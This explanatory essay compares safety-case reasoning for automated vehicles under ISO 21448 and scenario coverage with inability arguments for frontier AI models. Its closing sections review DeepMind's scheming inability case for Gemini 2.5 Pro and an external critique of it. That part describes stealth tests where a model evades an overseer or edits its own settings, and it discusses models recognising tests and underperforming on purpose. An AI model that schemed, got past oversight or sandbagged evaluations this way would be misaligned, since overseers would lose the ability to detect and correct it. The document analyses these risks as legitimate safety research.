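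Looking for combinations makes the list much longer, though. Forty triggering conditions form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, which reduces the advantage of counting causes instead of situations. Engineers can shorten the list by using what they know about the design. If 12 of the 40 conditions can impair the camera and eight others can impair the radar, only 96 pairs consist of one of each, few enough for a team to examine. This shortcut works only if the engineers' model of the car includes every way the components interact. For example, if the software discounts the radar whenever the camera reports a clear road, glare alone may cause a crash, and a search limited to the 96 pairs would miss it.

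Engineers must also estimate how often conditions occur together. Evening queues in winter tend to form at sunset, so glare and stopped lorries are not independent, just as heavy rain and floods are not. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that engineers who want to count a scenario's rarity towards safety must account for such dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions. Cieslik and colleagues describe such dependencies as a remaining challenge, so a safety case may well contain a rough estimate of them.

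### Evidence about unknown scenarios

Clause 11 covers Area 3 and requires the company to show that "residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence" (quoted by Reichenbächer and colleagues). The aim in ISO (2019) was looser: to shrink this area "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort". A company could meet that earlier aim by working hard, regardless of how much risk remained.

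Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, count 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating residual risk, including long-term fleet tests, exploratory driving on real roads, and random or systematic variation of a scenario's parameters. Driving that represents later use can bound the failure rate through the exposure formula. A directed search usually finds failures much faster, but it can't provide that bound on its own. For example, if engineers vary the sun's height and the lorry's colour in a simulator overnight and find 30 failures, they can work on fixing those 30, but they still don't know how often drivers will meet the failures the search missed.

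A search can also find only the hazards that its scenario format can represent. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) presents a method in which AI generates simulator layouts with conditions such as clutter, narrow passages and objects that hide others. If a layout makes the navigation software violate a safety boundary, the method flags it as an Area 3 scenario. Engineers can then treat it as a known hazard and work on a remedy that moves it to Area 1. The search may find a dangerous arrangement that no engineer would have drawn, but it will not discover glare unless the format includes lighting.

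The standard sets no numerical threshold for a "sufficiently low" risk. The company chooses a principle, such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable or preventing more harm than the system causes, and derives its own acceptance criterion from it. This flexibility is reasonable because the standard covers both emergency brakes and fully driverless cars, and traffic differs between countries. But two manufacturers could set very different limits for the same lorry problem and both claim to follow the standard. Birkemeyer and colleagues add that the standard has no metric for the size of the hazardous set or the completeness of scenario coverage. In their view, this leaves manufacturers unsure when they can release a system and legislators unsure which collections of scenarios are good enough.

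In the release judgement under clause 12, reviewers examine the results of all the earlier steps, and the company must argue that it has achieved the safety of the intended functionality. That argument is the basis for a recommendation on release. For the lorry, reviewers would want to see that the remedy works, that the remaining glare failures are rare enough, and that exploration no longer reveals serious new causes. Monitoring continues after release under clause 13.

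### Companion documents and the revision

Two newer ISO documents bear on these steps. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. A draft quoted by Betschinske and colleagues deals with Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. It suggests that about as much real-world test driving "seems appropriate" for them as for current Level 2 systems, which a driver supervises constantly. Betschinske and colleagues object that deriving the distance for higher levels of automation in the same way as for Level 2 would give an infeasible target. The distance suggested in the draft is practical, but so little driving could not support the stronger safety claim on its own. Most of the support would have to come from the analysis of causes and from scenario tests.

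ISO/PAS 8800, which concerns artificial intelligence in road vehicles, widens the search for weaknesses, according to Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Safety analyses have traditionally left out components that engineers class as needing only ordinary quality management. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that such components can contribute to hazards once they contain AI, and that engineers must re-evaluate them to comply with ISO/PAS 8800. For example, software that adjusts the brightness of the camera image might belong to this class, but a bad adjustment at sunset could hide the lorry.

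ISO 21448 is under revision, and the 2022 edition remains current. *ISO/AWI 21448*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists 14 October 2025 as the start date. ISO began a study of a working draft on 3 July 2026. The published scope of the second edition is so far the same as that of the first.

The revisers have only limited evidence on how well the methods work. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, reviewed 51 papers published between 2018 and 2023, selected from 1,014 search results. Many of these papers propose a method and try it on a small scale. One analysis method had been applied only to emergency braking, a study of bad weather covered only fog, and a system for monitoring the operational design domain had not been tested in real traffic. Patel and colleagues also found that some approaches rely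 heavily on expert knowledge, so their effectiveness varies from case to case. Such papers show that engineers can carry out the steps of the standard, but they are much weaker evidence that the steps find most of the causes that matter.

### Causes that nobody has imagined

The main objection to this way of arguing is that analysts can list only the causes they think of. If they miss one, the second premise may be false, however carefully they analyse the causes they listed.

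The standard does not require the list of causes to be complete at the start. Area 3 exists because engineers expect to have missed some. Exploration and field monitoring should add new causes to the list, and statistical testing should limit the risk from those still missing.

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), Adee, Gansch and colleagues tested part of this reply at Bosch. Two experts first listed conditions that might make a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, miss an object. Their list included reflections, weather and objects hidden behind others. The researchers built these conditions into a statistical model and trained it on 80% of their road data. They then searched the other 20% for scenes to which the model assigned a low probability. This left about 4% of the test scenes, few enough for the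 experts to examine one by one.

The experts examined 62 scenes with unexpected results for missed objects. They identified possible new triggering conditions in 33 and found no explanation for the other 29. They named traffic density 20 times and cars loaded on a trailer five times. Adding traffic density to the model reduced the number of improbable scenes by about a quarter. The experts also suggested that it might matter whether a vehicle was parked or moving, but they rejected the idea because adding it made the model worse.

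The experiment partly supports the reply, because recorded data corrected the experts' list with manageable effort. But the first list omitted traffic density, which shows that experts can overlook ordinary conditions. The method also depends on what the car has recorded. The data contained 199,645 points from motorways and only 863 from urban roads, too few to establish whether the type of road mattered. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that it is still a challenge to argue that such a model is complete.

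Automated scenario generation has a similar limit. Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles and found that no automated approach covered everything likely to matter on real roads. The missing elements included snow, gravel, motorbikes and yellow lane markings.

If a cause appears in neither the experts' list nor the recordings, the company has to rely on the statistical part of clause 11, and therefore on the very long test distances that the exposure formula requires.

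## How scenario-based validation argues from coverage

Engineers use scenario-based validation to avoid having to drive such long distances. A car on a quiet motorway can drive for hours without meeting anything that might make it crash, so they would learn very little from most of a 300-million-mile test. Instead, they can describe the operational design domain as a set of scenario types, such as cut-ins and crossing pedestrians, vary the speeds and distances in each type, and concentrate their tests on the difficult versions. If they also know how often each version occurs on real roads, they can turn the results into an estimated crash rate.

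Scenario-based validation has two advantages over the arguments from long use and from causes. A test of the whole car can reveal a failure even if nobody knows which component is weak. Engineers can also repeat all their simulated tests after a software update, which they can't do with road miles.

### From a scenario type to a concrete test

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail, which Cieslik and colleagues list as functional, logical and concrete. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a car cuts in from the left". A logical scenario adds a range for each parameter. Birkemeyer and colleagues give the example of a car driving through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses the street at 2 to 6 km/h. A concrete scenario has one value for each parameter, so a computer or a test driver can run it.

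For a cut-in on a motorway, engineers might choose these ranges:

| Parameter | Range | Step | Number of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 80 to 130 km/h | 10 km/h | 6 |
| How much slower the other car is | 0 to 60 km/h | 10 km/h | 7 |
| Gap when it enters the lane | 5 to 60 m | 5 m | 12 |
| Duration of its lane change | 2 to 6 s | 1 s | 5 |

The ranges give 6 × 7 × 12 × 5 = 2,520 concrete tests. A computer running one per second would finish in 42 minutes. The engineers could then repeat a few dozen on a track with a soft dummy car and use road driving to check whether real cut-ins fall within the ranges.

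Most of the tests have to be virtual. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from ASAM, an association that standardises formats for vehicle testing, points out that there are too many possible scenarios to test physically and that engineers can't reproduce real traffic exactly. ASAM also found that the draft of ISO 21448 gave no details on how to combine simulation with track tests and real driving, although it considered this combination crucial.

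### From test results to a crash rate

To estimate a crash rate, engineers divide each scenario type into regions, such as short-gap and long-gap cut-ins, and add up the risk from all of them:

crash rate = sum over regions of (occurrences per mile × chance of a crash per occurrence)

Suppose that a car meets a cut-in every 10 miles and that one cut-in in 1,000 is demanding, with a short gap and a large difference in speed. Engineers simulate 5,000 demanding cut-ins, and the car crashes in 100 of them, or 2%. The estimated rate is

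0.1 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.000002 crashes per mile

or one crash per 500,000 miles. A fleet driving at random would need about 50 million miles to produce 100 such crashes.

The estimate is too low if the car sometimes crashes in cut-ins that the engineers considered easy. If one ordinary cut-in in 100,000 ends in a crash, the total rate rises by half, and testing only demanding cut-ins would never reveal it. By the exposure formula, engineers would need about 300,000 crash-free tests of ordinary cut-ins to show, at 95% confidence, that the crash rate in them is no higher than one in 100,000. They can run that many in simulation, but they have to remember to test the easy cut-ins as well as the demanding ones.

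According to a review by Birkemeyer and colleagues, no established technique in 2023 both represented the domain and focused on its dangerous cases. Techniques that search for the worst case find failures quickly but don't explore the whole space. Techniques that systematically combine scenario elements explore more of it but don't target dangerous cases. Recorded traffic provides realistic scenarios, but only of the kinds in the recordings. Birkemeyer and colleagues recommended combining the techniques and finding a separate way to judge the resulting tests. One suggestion was mutation testing, in which engineers plant faults in the driving software and count how many the tests detect.

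In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) made the search for rare crashes faster by training simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments when these mattered most. They then corrected the results for how seldom real drivers do so. They drove a real automated car on test tracks among these simulated cars and found that the method sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. This is strong evidence that engineers can measure rare crashes caused by traffic without driving the full distance. However, the correction depends on how accurately the researchers model human driving, and a search over other cars' manoeuvres does not cover hazards such as a flooded lane.

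ISO has also published ISO 34505, on evaluating scenarios and generating test cases. BSI, the British standards body, issued it as *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025).

### Whether simulated results hold on the road

Small errors in a simulator can change the outcome of demanding cases. Suppose the simulated car detects a cut-in 0.2 seconds earlier than the real one would. If the car cutting in is 10 metres per second slower, the real car loses another 2 metres of its gap before detecting it. Cut-ins with less than 2 metres to spare in the simulator would end in crashes on the road.

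Engineers can look for such errors by running the same concrete scenarios in the simulator and on a track, then comparing when the car detects the other vehicle, how hard it brakes and where it stops. If the results agree closely at gaps of 20 and 30 metres, engineers have good reason to trust the simulator at 25 metres in the same weather, but little reason to trust it in heavy spray, which changes what the sensors receive. A track test in spray would help, but the simulator is hardest to check in conditions that engineers can't reproduce on a track.

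Regulators have begun to ask for this evidence. The EU law on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, includes criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains. A June 2026 proposal to amend the draft UN rules would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to the summary in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. An assessor could then reject a simulated result from outside the documented scope, even if the simulator looks realistic.

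### Three meanings of coverage

A statement that tests "cover" a domain can mean different things:

| What the tests cover | What full coverage means | A failure that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario types | At least one test of every type | The car handles the tested cut-in but not one with a shorter gap |
| Parameter ranges | Every chosen value of each parameter appears in a test | A short gap is dangerous only when the speed difference is large |
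| Combinations | Every pair, or every group of three, appears in a test | The failure needs more conditions, or a value between two steps |

In the cut-in example, one test covers the scenario type. Twelve tests are enough to use every value in the table at least once, because no parameter has more than 12 values. Covering every combination of the chosen values takes 2,520 tests. A company could therefore report 100% coverage after one test, 12 tests or 2,520 tests, so a reader needs to know which kind of coverage the company means.

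Even 2,520 tests leave values untested between the steps. If the car fails only at gaps between 16 and 19 metres, tests at 15 and 20 metres will miss the failure. Engineers can add tests where the results change sharply, for example between a gap where the car stops easily and one where it nearly crashes. This works well when risk rises smoothly as the gap shrinks, but it can miss an isolated failure among easy cases.

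A high coverage figure can also come from many easy scenarios. According to de Gelder (2025), the European SUNRISE project supports safety cases with measures of criticality and complexity as well as coverage.

### Testing every pair and triple

Coverage of combinations offers a way to reduce the 244 million tests in the earlier example, where 12 conditions had five values each. There are 66 ways to choose two of the 12 conditions, and each pair of conditions has 25 combinations of values:

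66 × 25 = 1,650 value pairs

There are 220 ways to choose three conditions, with 125 combinations each:

220 × 125 = 27,500 value triples

Every test sets all 12 conditions, so it includes 66 pairs and 220 triples. If engineers choose each test to include as many untested pairs as possible, they need at most 182 tests to cover all 1,650 pairs. The same method applied to triples needs at most 1,273 tests. Any method needs at least 25 tests for pairs and 125 for triples, because two conditions have 25 combinations, three have 125, and each test covers only one of them.

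If a particular pair of values always causes a failure, whatever the other ten conditions are, 182 tests are certain to reveal it. The stopped lorry in low sun is such a pair. Judging by Waymo's description, a flooded lane on a higher-speed road is another. The tests reveal the failure only if both conditions are on the list, the simulator represents them properly, and the other conditions in the test don't hide it. For example, a slow-moving car might stop in time despite detecting the lorry late.

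The reduction in tests is smaller when failures depend on more conditions. The pickup in Phoenix faced backwards, sat at an angle, extended across two lanes and was being towed, so the prediction error may have depended on all four conditions. Tests chosen to cover every combination of three values might not include that combination of four. For a failure that depends on six particular values, the 1,273 tests can cover at most about 8% of the possible combinations.

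Engineers have some reason to expect that failures in software made of explicit rules need few conditions, because a rule often depends on only two or three inputs. That reason doesn't apply to a neural network that interprets camera images, because it combines thousands of inputs at once. Engineers can examine their known failures by changing one condition at a time to see which ones were necessary. If nearly all the failures needed three or fewer, that would support testing combinations of three conditions. But failures that need few conditions are the easiest to find, so the known failures are probably simpler than failures in general.

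### Foreseeable and preventable accidents

Since tests can't cover everything, some frameworks limit what the safety case has to claim. ISO 34502, the 2022 standard on scenario-based safety evaluation, addresses risks that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Cieslik and colleagues trace a similar division to Japan's proposed model of a "competent and careful" human driver, which became part of UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. An accident counts as preventable if the model driver would have avoided it.

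For a cut-in, engineers can calculate where the boundary lies. Suppose the other car keeps a constant speed and is slower by Δv. The driver behind closes the gap during the reaction time and then while braking, so the shortest gap that avoids a crash is

minimum gap = Δv × reaction time + Δv² / (2 × deceleration)

If the speed difference is 10 metres per second, and the model driver reacts in 1 second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the driver needs a gap of at least about 17 metres to avoid a crash. The automated car must therefore avoid a crash when another car cuts in 20 metres ahead. If the gap is 12 metres, the model driver would crash, so the safety case doesn't need to include a claim that the automated car would do better.

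The test is easier to pass if the model driver reacts more slowly. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the minimum gap is about 22 metres, so the cut-in at 20 metres becomes unpreventable.

"Foreseeable" also needs a boundary. Engineers might set it from recorded traffic by excluding the most extreme 1 in 100,000 cut-ins. If a car meets a cut-in every 10 miles, it will meet an excluded one about once per million miles. A fleet that drives 300 million miles would meet about 300 of them.

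Limiting the claim in this way is reasonable because no car can avoid every collision, and a manufacturer needs to know what it has to achieve before it can design anything. But the limit changes the claim from "the car is safe in its domain" to "the car avoids foreseeable accidents that a careful driver would avoid". The narrower claim provides no evidence about the remaining situations. An attentive driver could stop before a flooded lane, so that accident is preventable, but the claim covers it only if someone judged it foreseeable. An assessor should base that judgement on what happens on local roads, because otherwise a company could reduce its obligations by listing fewer situations.

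### Waymo's tests and release decisions

Waymo's three basic types of testing are simulation, closed-course testing and public-road testing, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company tests situations in which another road user creates a conflict and the car must act urgently. Waymo draws these scenarios from human crash data, its own test driving and expert knowledge of the operational design domain. It runs them in simulations, some of which use sensor data from tracks and roads, and compares the car's collisions and serious injuries with those of a model driver who is unimpaired and always watches the conflict.

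This comparison is demanding, because real drivers are sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But the tests cover only conflicts that another road user starts, so a car could pass every test and still drive into deep water.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists collision-avoidance testing as one of several criteria Waymo uses to approve a software release, along with the predicted risk of collisions. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that Waymo then monitors whether the car meets the metrics on which the approval was based. The combination is stronger than any one part because a prediction based on representative driving can include situations that nobody selected as a conflict. For very rare situations, though, that prediction will rest on little or no data.

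### What the UN regulation requires

Two closely matched UN regulations on automated driving make coverage part of a vehicle's approval. UN Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, which should include the EU and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt through their own laws. Under both, the safety case must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

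Regulation 185 was still a draft open to objections in December 2026. Under the United Nations procedure, it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement raise objections. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027 as the starting date.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, from a company that sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the main requirements:

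- The manufacturer must describe how it finds and generates scenarios for normal driving, for critical situations and for failures of the system.
- The safety case must state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD means the operational design domain.
- The tests must provide reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the boundaries of the domain.
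- Assessors must check that the results from simulation, tracks and real roads are sufficient in combination.

Real-world testing is one of the three sources that assessors have to consider, so Foretellix goes too far when it concludes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. However, a company can't present its mileage without explaining how the tests relate to the domain.

The manufacturer chooses its own coverage measure and target and has to justify both. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said at a March 2026 meeting that the rules relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. This suits a technology that varies so much between companies, but it leaves a great deal to the assessor's judgment.

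Guidance for assessors could narrow the differences. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed that assessors judge coverage by the operating environment, the car's driving abilities, the types of scenario and compliance with road rules. The Commission acknowledged that none of these alone could robustly document coverage, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also records another proposal from the same day, in which the Commission encouraged manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios but removed a reference to statistical methods for assessing sample size. A manufacturer that doesn't use such methods can explain why it ran 10,000 tests without calculating what failure rate they could have detected.

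GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes a proposal that would let manufacturers explain their own version of the human benchmark, a competent and careful driver, without presuming any approach is better than another. One company could then choose a driver who needs a 17-metre gap and another a driver who needs 22 metres. An assessor who reads both cases would notice the difference, but the public would see only that both cars had met the standard.

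For the autumn, GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document submitted for the UN forum's November session, a series of workshops on applying the rules, and a new task force on exchanging information about scenarios. 王 reported in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) that China's own mandatory standard, then awaiting approval, adds standardised test scenarios to the UN approach. Standard scenarios make cars easier to compare, though manufacturers may tune their cars to pass them.

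### Scenario types missing from the catalogue

A coverage figure is the share of a list that has been tested. Suppose a company has tested all 40 scenario types in its catalogue and reports 100% coverage. If its domain actually contains 45 types, the tests cover 89% of them, but the company can't tell this from its figure.

A catalogue built from recorded driving can include everything in the recordings and still miss part of the domain. Research on generating scenarios adds to this problem. Birkemeyer and colleagues found that it concentrated on moving road users and gave less attention to temporary changes such as construction sites and road closures. Their review also listed a traffic light with a broken bulb among the missing elements. Engineers can easily add such a case once someone has thought of it. Whether they can estimate how many types they have yet to meet is a separate statistical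 question.

The coverage figure can even fall because a company has learned more about its domain. A company that stopped looking for new types of scenario would keep its 100%, while one whose test drivers found a 41st type would drop to about 98% until its engineers had tested it, although the car was unchanged.

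## How frontier model safety cases argue from inability

A catalogue of road scenarios can be useful even if it misses a few types, but trying to catalogue a language model's possible inputs would be hopeless. If a model's vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of only ten tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, but odd inputs can matter. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that was found, only after its release, to consistently give instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code.

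Developers have therefore turned to inability arguments, which don't require a list of inputs. A model that doesn't know how to build a bomb can't explain it in Morse code or in any other form. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would probably rely on such arguments. According to Goemans, Buhl and colleagues in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), developers were already largely relying on them, openly or not.

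### The inference

In its simplest form, the argument is:

1. The harm requires capability C.
2. Strong attempts to make the model show C have failed, so the model lacks C.
3. Therefore no input can make the model cause the harm, including inputs that nobody has tested.

A conclusion of inability is stronger than anything a mileage record or a coverage figure can support. It allows for no failures, and it applies to users who search for weak points as well as to ordinary ones. It also doesn't depend on the model refusing harmful requests, because it concerns what the model can do without any safeguards.

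But either premise can be false. There may be a way to cause the harm without C, or the model may have C even though the tests failed to bring it out.

### From a harm to a test

In Goemans and colleagues' safety case template for cyberattacks, developers begin with risk models, each naming an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators can't try this on a real power station, so they choose safe proxy tasks that should be good indicators of the dangerous capability. Many are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a test system. The developer can claim inability if the model doesn't raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker.

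Developers concentrate on the attacks that require the least skill, because a model that can't help with an easy attack probably can't help with a hard one. This inference is sensible for people but less reliable for AI models, which may find different things difficult. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on a family of models, describes tests on AI research tasks on which human experts can make significant progress in eight hours. Google set the warning level above human performance because it expected such short, self-contained tasks to be especially easy for AI systems.

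The template helps least with kinds of cyberattack that nobody has seen before. Goemans and colleagues use tests to argue inability only for conventional attacks, because nobody can say which capabilities a novel one would need. The developer therefore has to watch for novel attacks after release, and revise the safety case or take the model offline if one appears. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for this plan: the harm may come faster than the developer can respond, and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

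### Getting a model to show what it can do

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full abilities, which a plain question often fails to do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, which observed that models that fail without tools or other support often succeed with better elicitation. A statement about a model's capabilities that omits how evaluators elicited them is therefore "a claim about a testing configuration".

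The simplest remedy is to repeat each test more times. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts will usually fail a single attempt, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Evaluators can also rewrite the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and add scaffolding, which is software that helps a model plan and act over many steps.

Fine-tuning is a stronger method. Evaluators train the model on demonstrations of people doing the proxy task. If the model still fails, there is better reason to think it lacks the capability. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this the gold standard but warns that it can miss a capability if there are too few demonstrations or if the model could do the task by a method they don't show. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, and fine-tuning may not always overcome this.

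How hard evaluators should try to elicit a model's capabilities depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for unsophisticated attackers, but a state might have a private database of software vulnerabilities that evaluators can't match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks on this point. The framework lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, but doesn't relate them to what attackers might do.

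### Safety margins

Because elicitation is imperfect, developers can set their limits well below the level they consider dangerous. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company takes extra measures. Evaluators compare a model's test results with lower alert thresholds. If it stays below a threshold, Google considers it unlikely that any model will reach the critical level before the next regular tests.

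Suppose the critical level is a score of 60 and today's model scores 30. Better scaffolding might add 15 points and the next model another 10, for a total of 55, so the argument would still hold. If today's model scored 40, the same improvements would take it to 65, above the critical level. The alert threshold should therefore be no higher than 35.

The calculation assumes that progress comes in steps no larger than expected. It is harder to defend if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then train the model further, and the developer can't recall it, so the margin has to be large enough to cover any capabilities outsiders might add later.

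### A cap on capability or a map of causes

Under ISO 21448, engineers map the causes of hazardous behaviour. An inability argument instead relies on a limit to what the system can do, which holds whatever causes the behaviour. Some vehicles have such limits too. A delivery robot whose motor can't drive it faster than 6 km/h on level ground won't hit anyone there at 50 km/h, whether in fog, low sun or conditions that nobody has listed.

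Engineers chose the robot's motor, however, and can calculate its top speed. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them in advance. Developers therefore have to infer the limit of those capabilities from tests the model fails. They seldom have a physical explanation to support that inference, like the one engineers have for radar in glare.

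When engineers miss one cause, they overlook one group of situations, and the rest of their analysis may still be sound. A developer's mistake about a capability has wider consequences because it invalidates the argument for all inputs.

Feakins and colleagues suggest that developers could also change their training methods to limit what a model can do with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This would bring AI safety cases closer to ISO 21448 and give developers a reason to expect that the model lacks the capability, besides its failure on tests.

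### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case covering Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. It claims that even if Gemini had such goals, it couldn't cause severe harm when used inside the company.

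According to the case, a scheming model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without raising suspicion, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting in which the model runs. The case sets the bar for situational awareness at a "basic" level, but the bar for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The reason given for the high bar for stealth is that oversight has historically prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

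Since the harm requires both capabilities, DeepMind needs to show only that one is missing:

1. Severe harm through scheming requires top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.
3. Therefore the model can't cause severe harm through scheming, even in situations that nobody has tested.

In *Gemini 2.5*, researchers gave the model scaffolding and 50 attempts at each task. In one stealth task, the model handles customer-support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking the company's rules, but it must do so without an overseer noticing. The model solved two of the five stealth tasks. It succeeded in about 44% of attempts at a task called Decision Sabotage and about 35% at one called Oversight Pattern, which was similar to human performance.

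Many of the situational-awareness tasks required the model to realise that it had to change its own settings. For example, it might need to turn off a swear-word filter before it could write an angry email. The researchers counted two of the 11 tasks as solved. On eight of the others, the model failed all 50 attempts.

Fifty failures in a row are good evidence that a model can't do a task reliably, but by the exposure formula they rule out only success rates above about 6% at 95% confidence. A model with a 1% success rate would still succeed about 100 times in 10,000 attempts. The difference between being unable to do a task reliably and being unable to do it at all matters when a single success can do severe harm.

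The researchers also ran these tests on a preview version from March 2025, but Google's conclusion about critical capability levels covered versions up to June. For the later versions, the conclusion depends on the model not having improved too much since March.

The case should be more robust because it holds if either the claim about stealth or the claim about situational awareness is right. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But both claims rely on the same kind of test, so a shared flaw such as weak elicitation could make them wrong together, raising that chance to as much as 10%.

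### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (27 April 2026) reports a review of the case by six people from outside the company. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They conceded that the case was "unusually explicit" about its structure, its dependence on tests and some of its own defeaters, compared with most public justifications for deploying frontier models. Few developers publish enough for outsiders to criticise them in such detail.

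The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claims about the tests. Gemini's failures suggested that it lacked top human-level stealth on these tasks and couldn't reliably change its settings when it needed to. The reviewers found only weak support for the claims that matter for deployment, which were that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness it would need in real use.

One reason was that nine of the 11 situational-awareness tasks essentially tested whether the model noticed that it had to edit a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Most of the tests also took place in a single session, but a model with memory could learn about its surroundings over many sessions. Researchers mainly tested the model by itself, whereas in use it would have tools, stored notes and company documents. If a document in its prompt describes the company's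 monitoring, the model doesn't have to work out how it operates.

Better tests could answer these criticisms, but not the reviewers' objection to the comparison with employees. DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers offered two counter-examples:

- On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems around the world. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone.
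- On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

In both events, a change reached an important system and the ordinary checks failed. Neither event required stealth close to that of the most skilled humans.

DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of that $1 billion, so the CrowdStrike example is better.

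The CrowdStrike incident is relevant to DeepMind's case about scheming even though the update was an accident. If an innocent mistake can pass ordinary checks, a model might get a harmful change through by disguising it as a mistake. That would take some stealth, though probably not the skill of the best human saboteur. The incident therefore contradicts a premise of DeepMind's argument, which fails as written. DeepMind could lower the bar for stealth, but Gemini's human-level results on two of the five tasks would then be harder to dismiss.

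The reviewers also described routes to severe harm that require neither capability. In one, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live system. The changes pass automated checks and a colleague approves them, but they later cause a failure in cloud services used by hospitals and airlines. Such routes are relevant even though the safety case was about scheming, because its headline claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" was not limited to scheming.

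The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google had used the case to decide on a release or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a release decision, which are demanding for exploratory work but right for anyone who wants to rely on the case to release a model.

### How rising capability removes the argument

Some of the same people then tried to reuse DeepMind's argument in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026). The paper's example is a hypothetical robotics company that wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write code for its robots. The company aims to show that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over three months of use is below 1 in 10,000. A single death or a loss of more than $10 million would count as unacceptable.

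Their draft safety case has a list of 18 defeaters, 11 of them aimed at the inability argument. The company could deal with some of these by doing more work. It could define "basic situational awareness" more precisely, for example, and replace the noisy human results with data from more people. Other defeaters in the list are likely to become more serious as models improve:

- A model with situational awareness could recognise a test and change its behaviour.
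- Tools, memory and scaffolding might give a model stealth that it lacked in the tests.
- A model might have abilities that no human has, and use them to get past oversight without human-level stealth.
- A model might follow strategies that no human would use, so a comparison with human performance could understate the risk.

Eventually the model may have the dangerous capability, and then better testing cannot make the inability argument valid. Developers are working towards this point because many dangerous capabilities are also useful. An agent that understands its surroundings can do more work, and stealth draws on the same planning and creativity that customers want.

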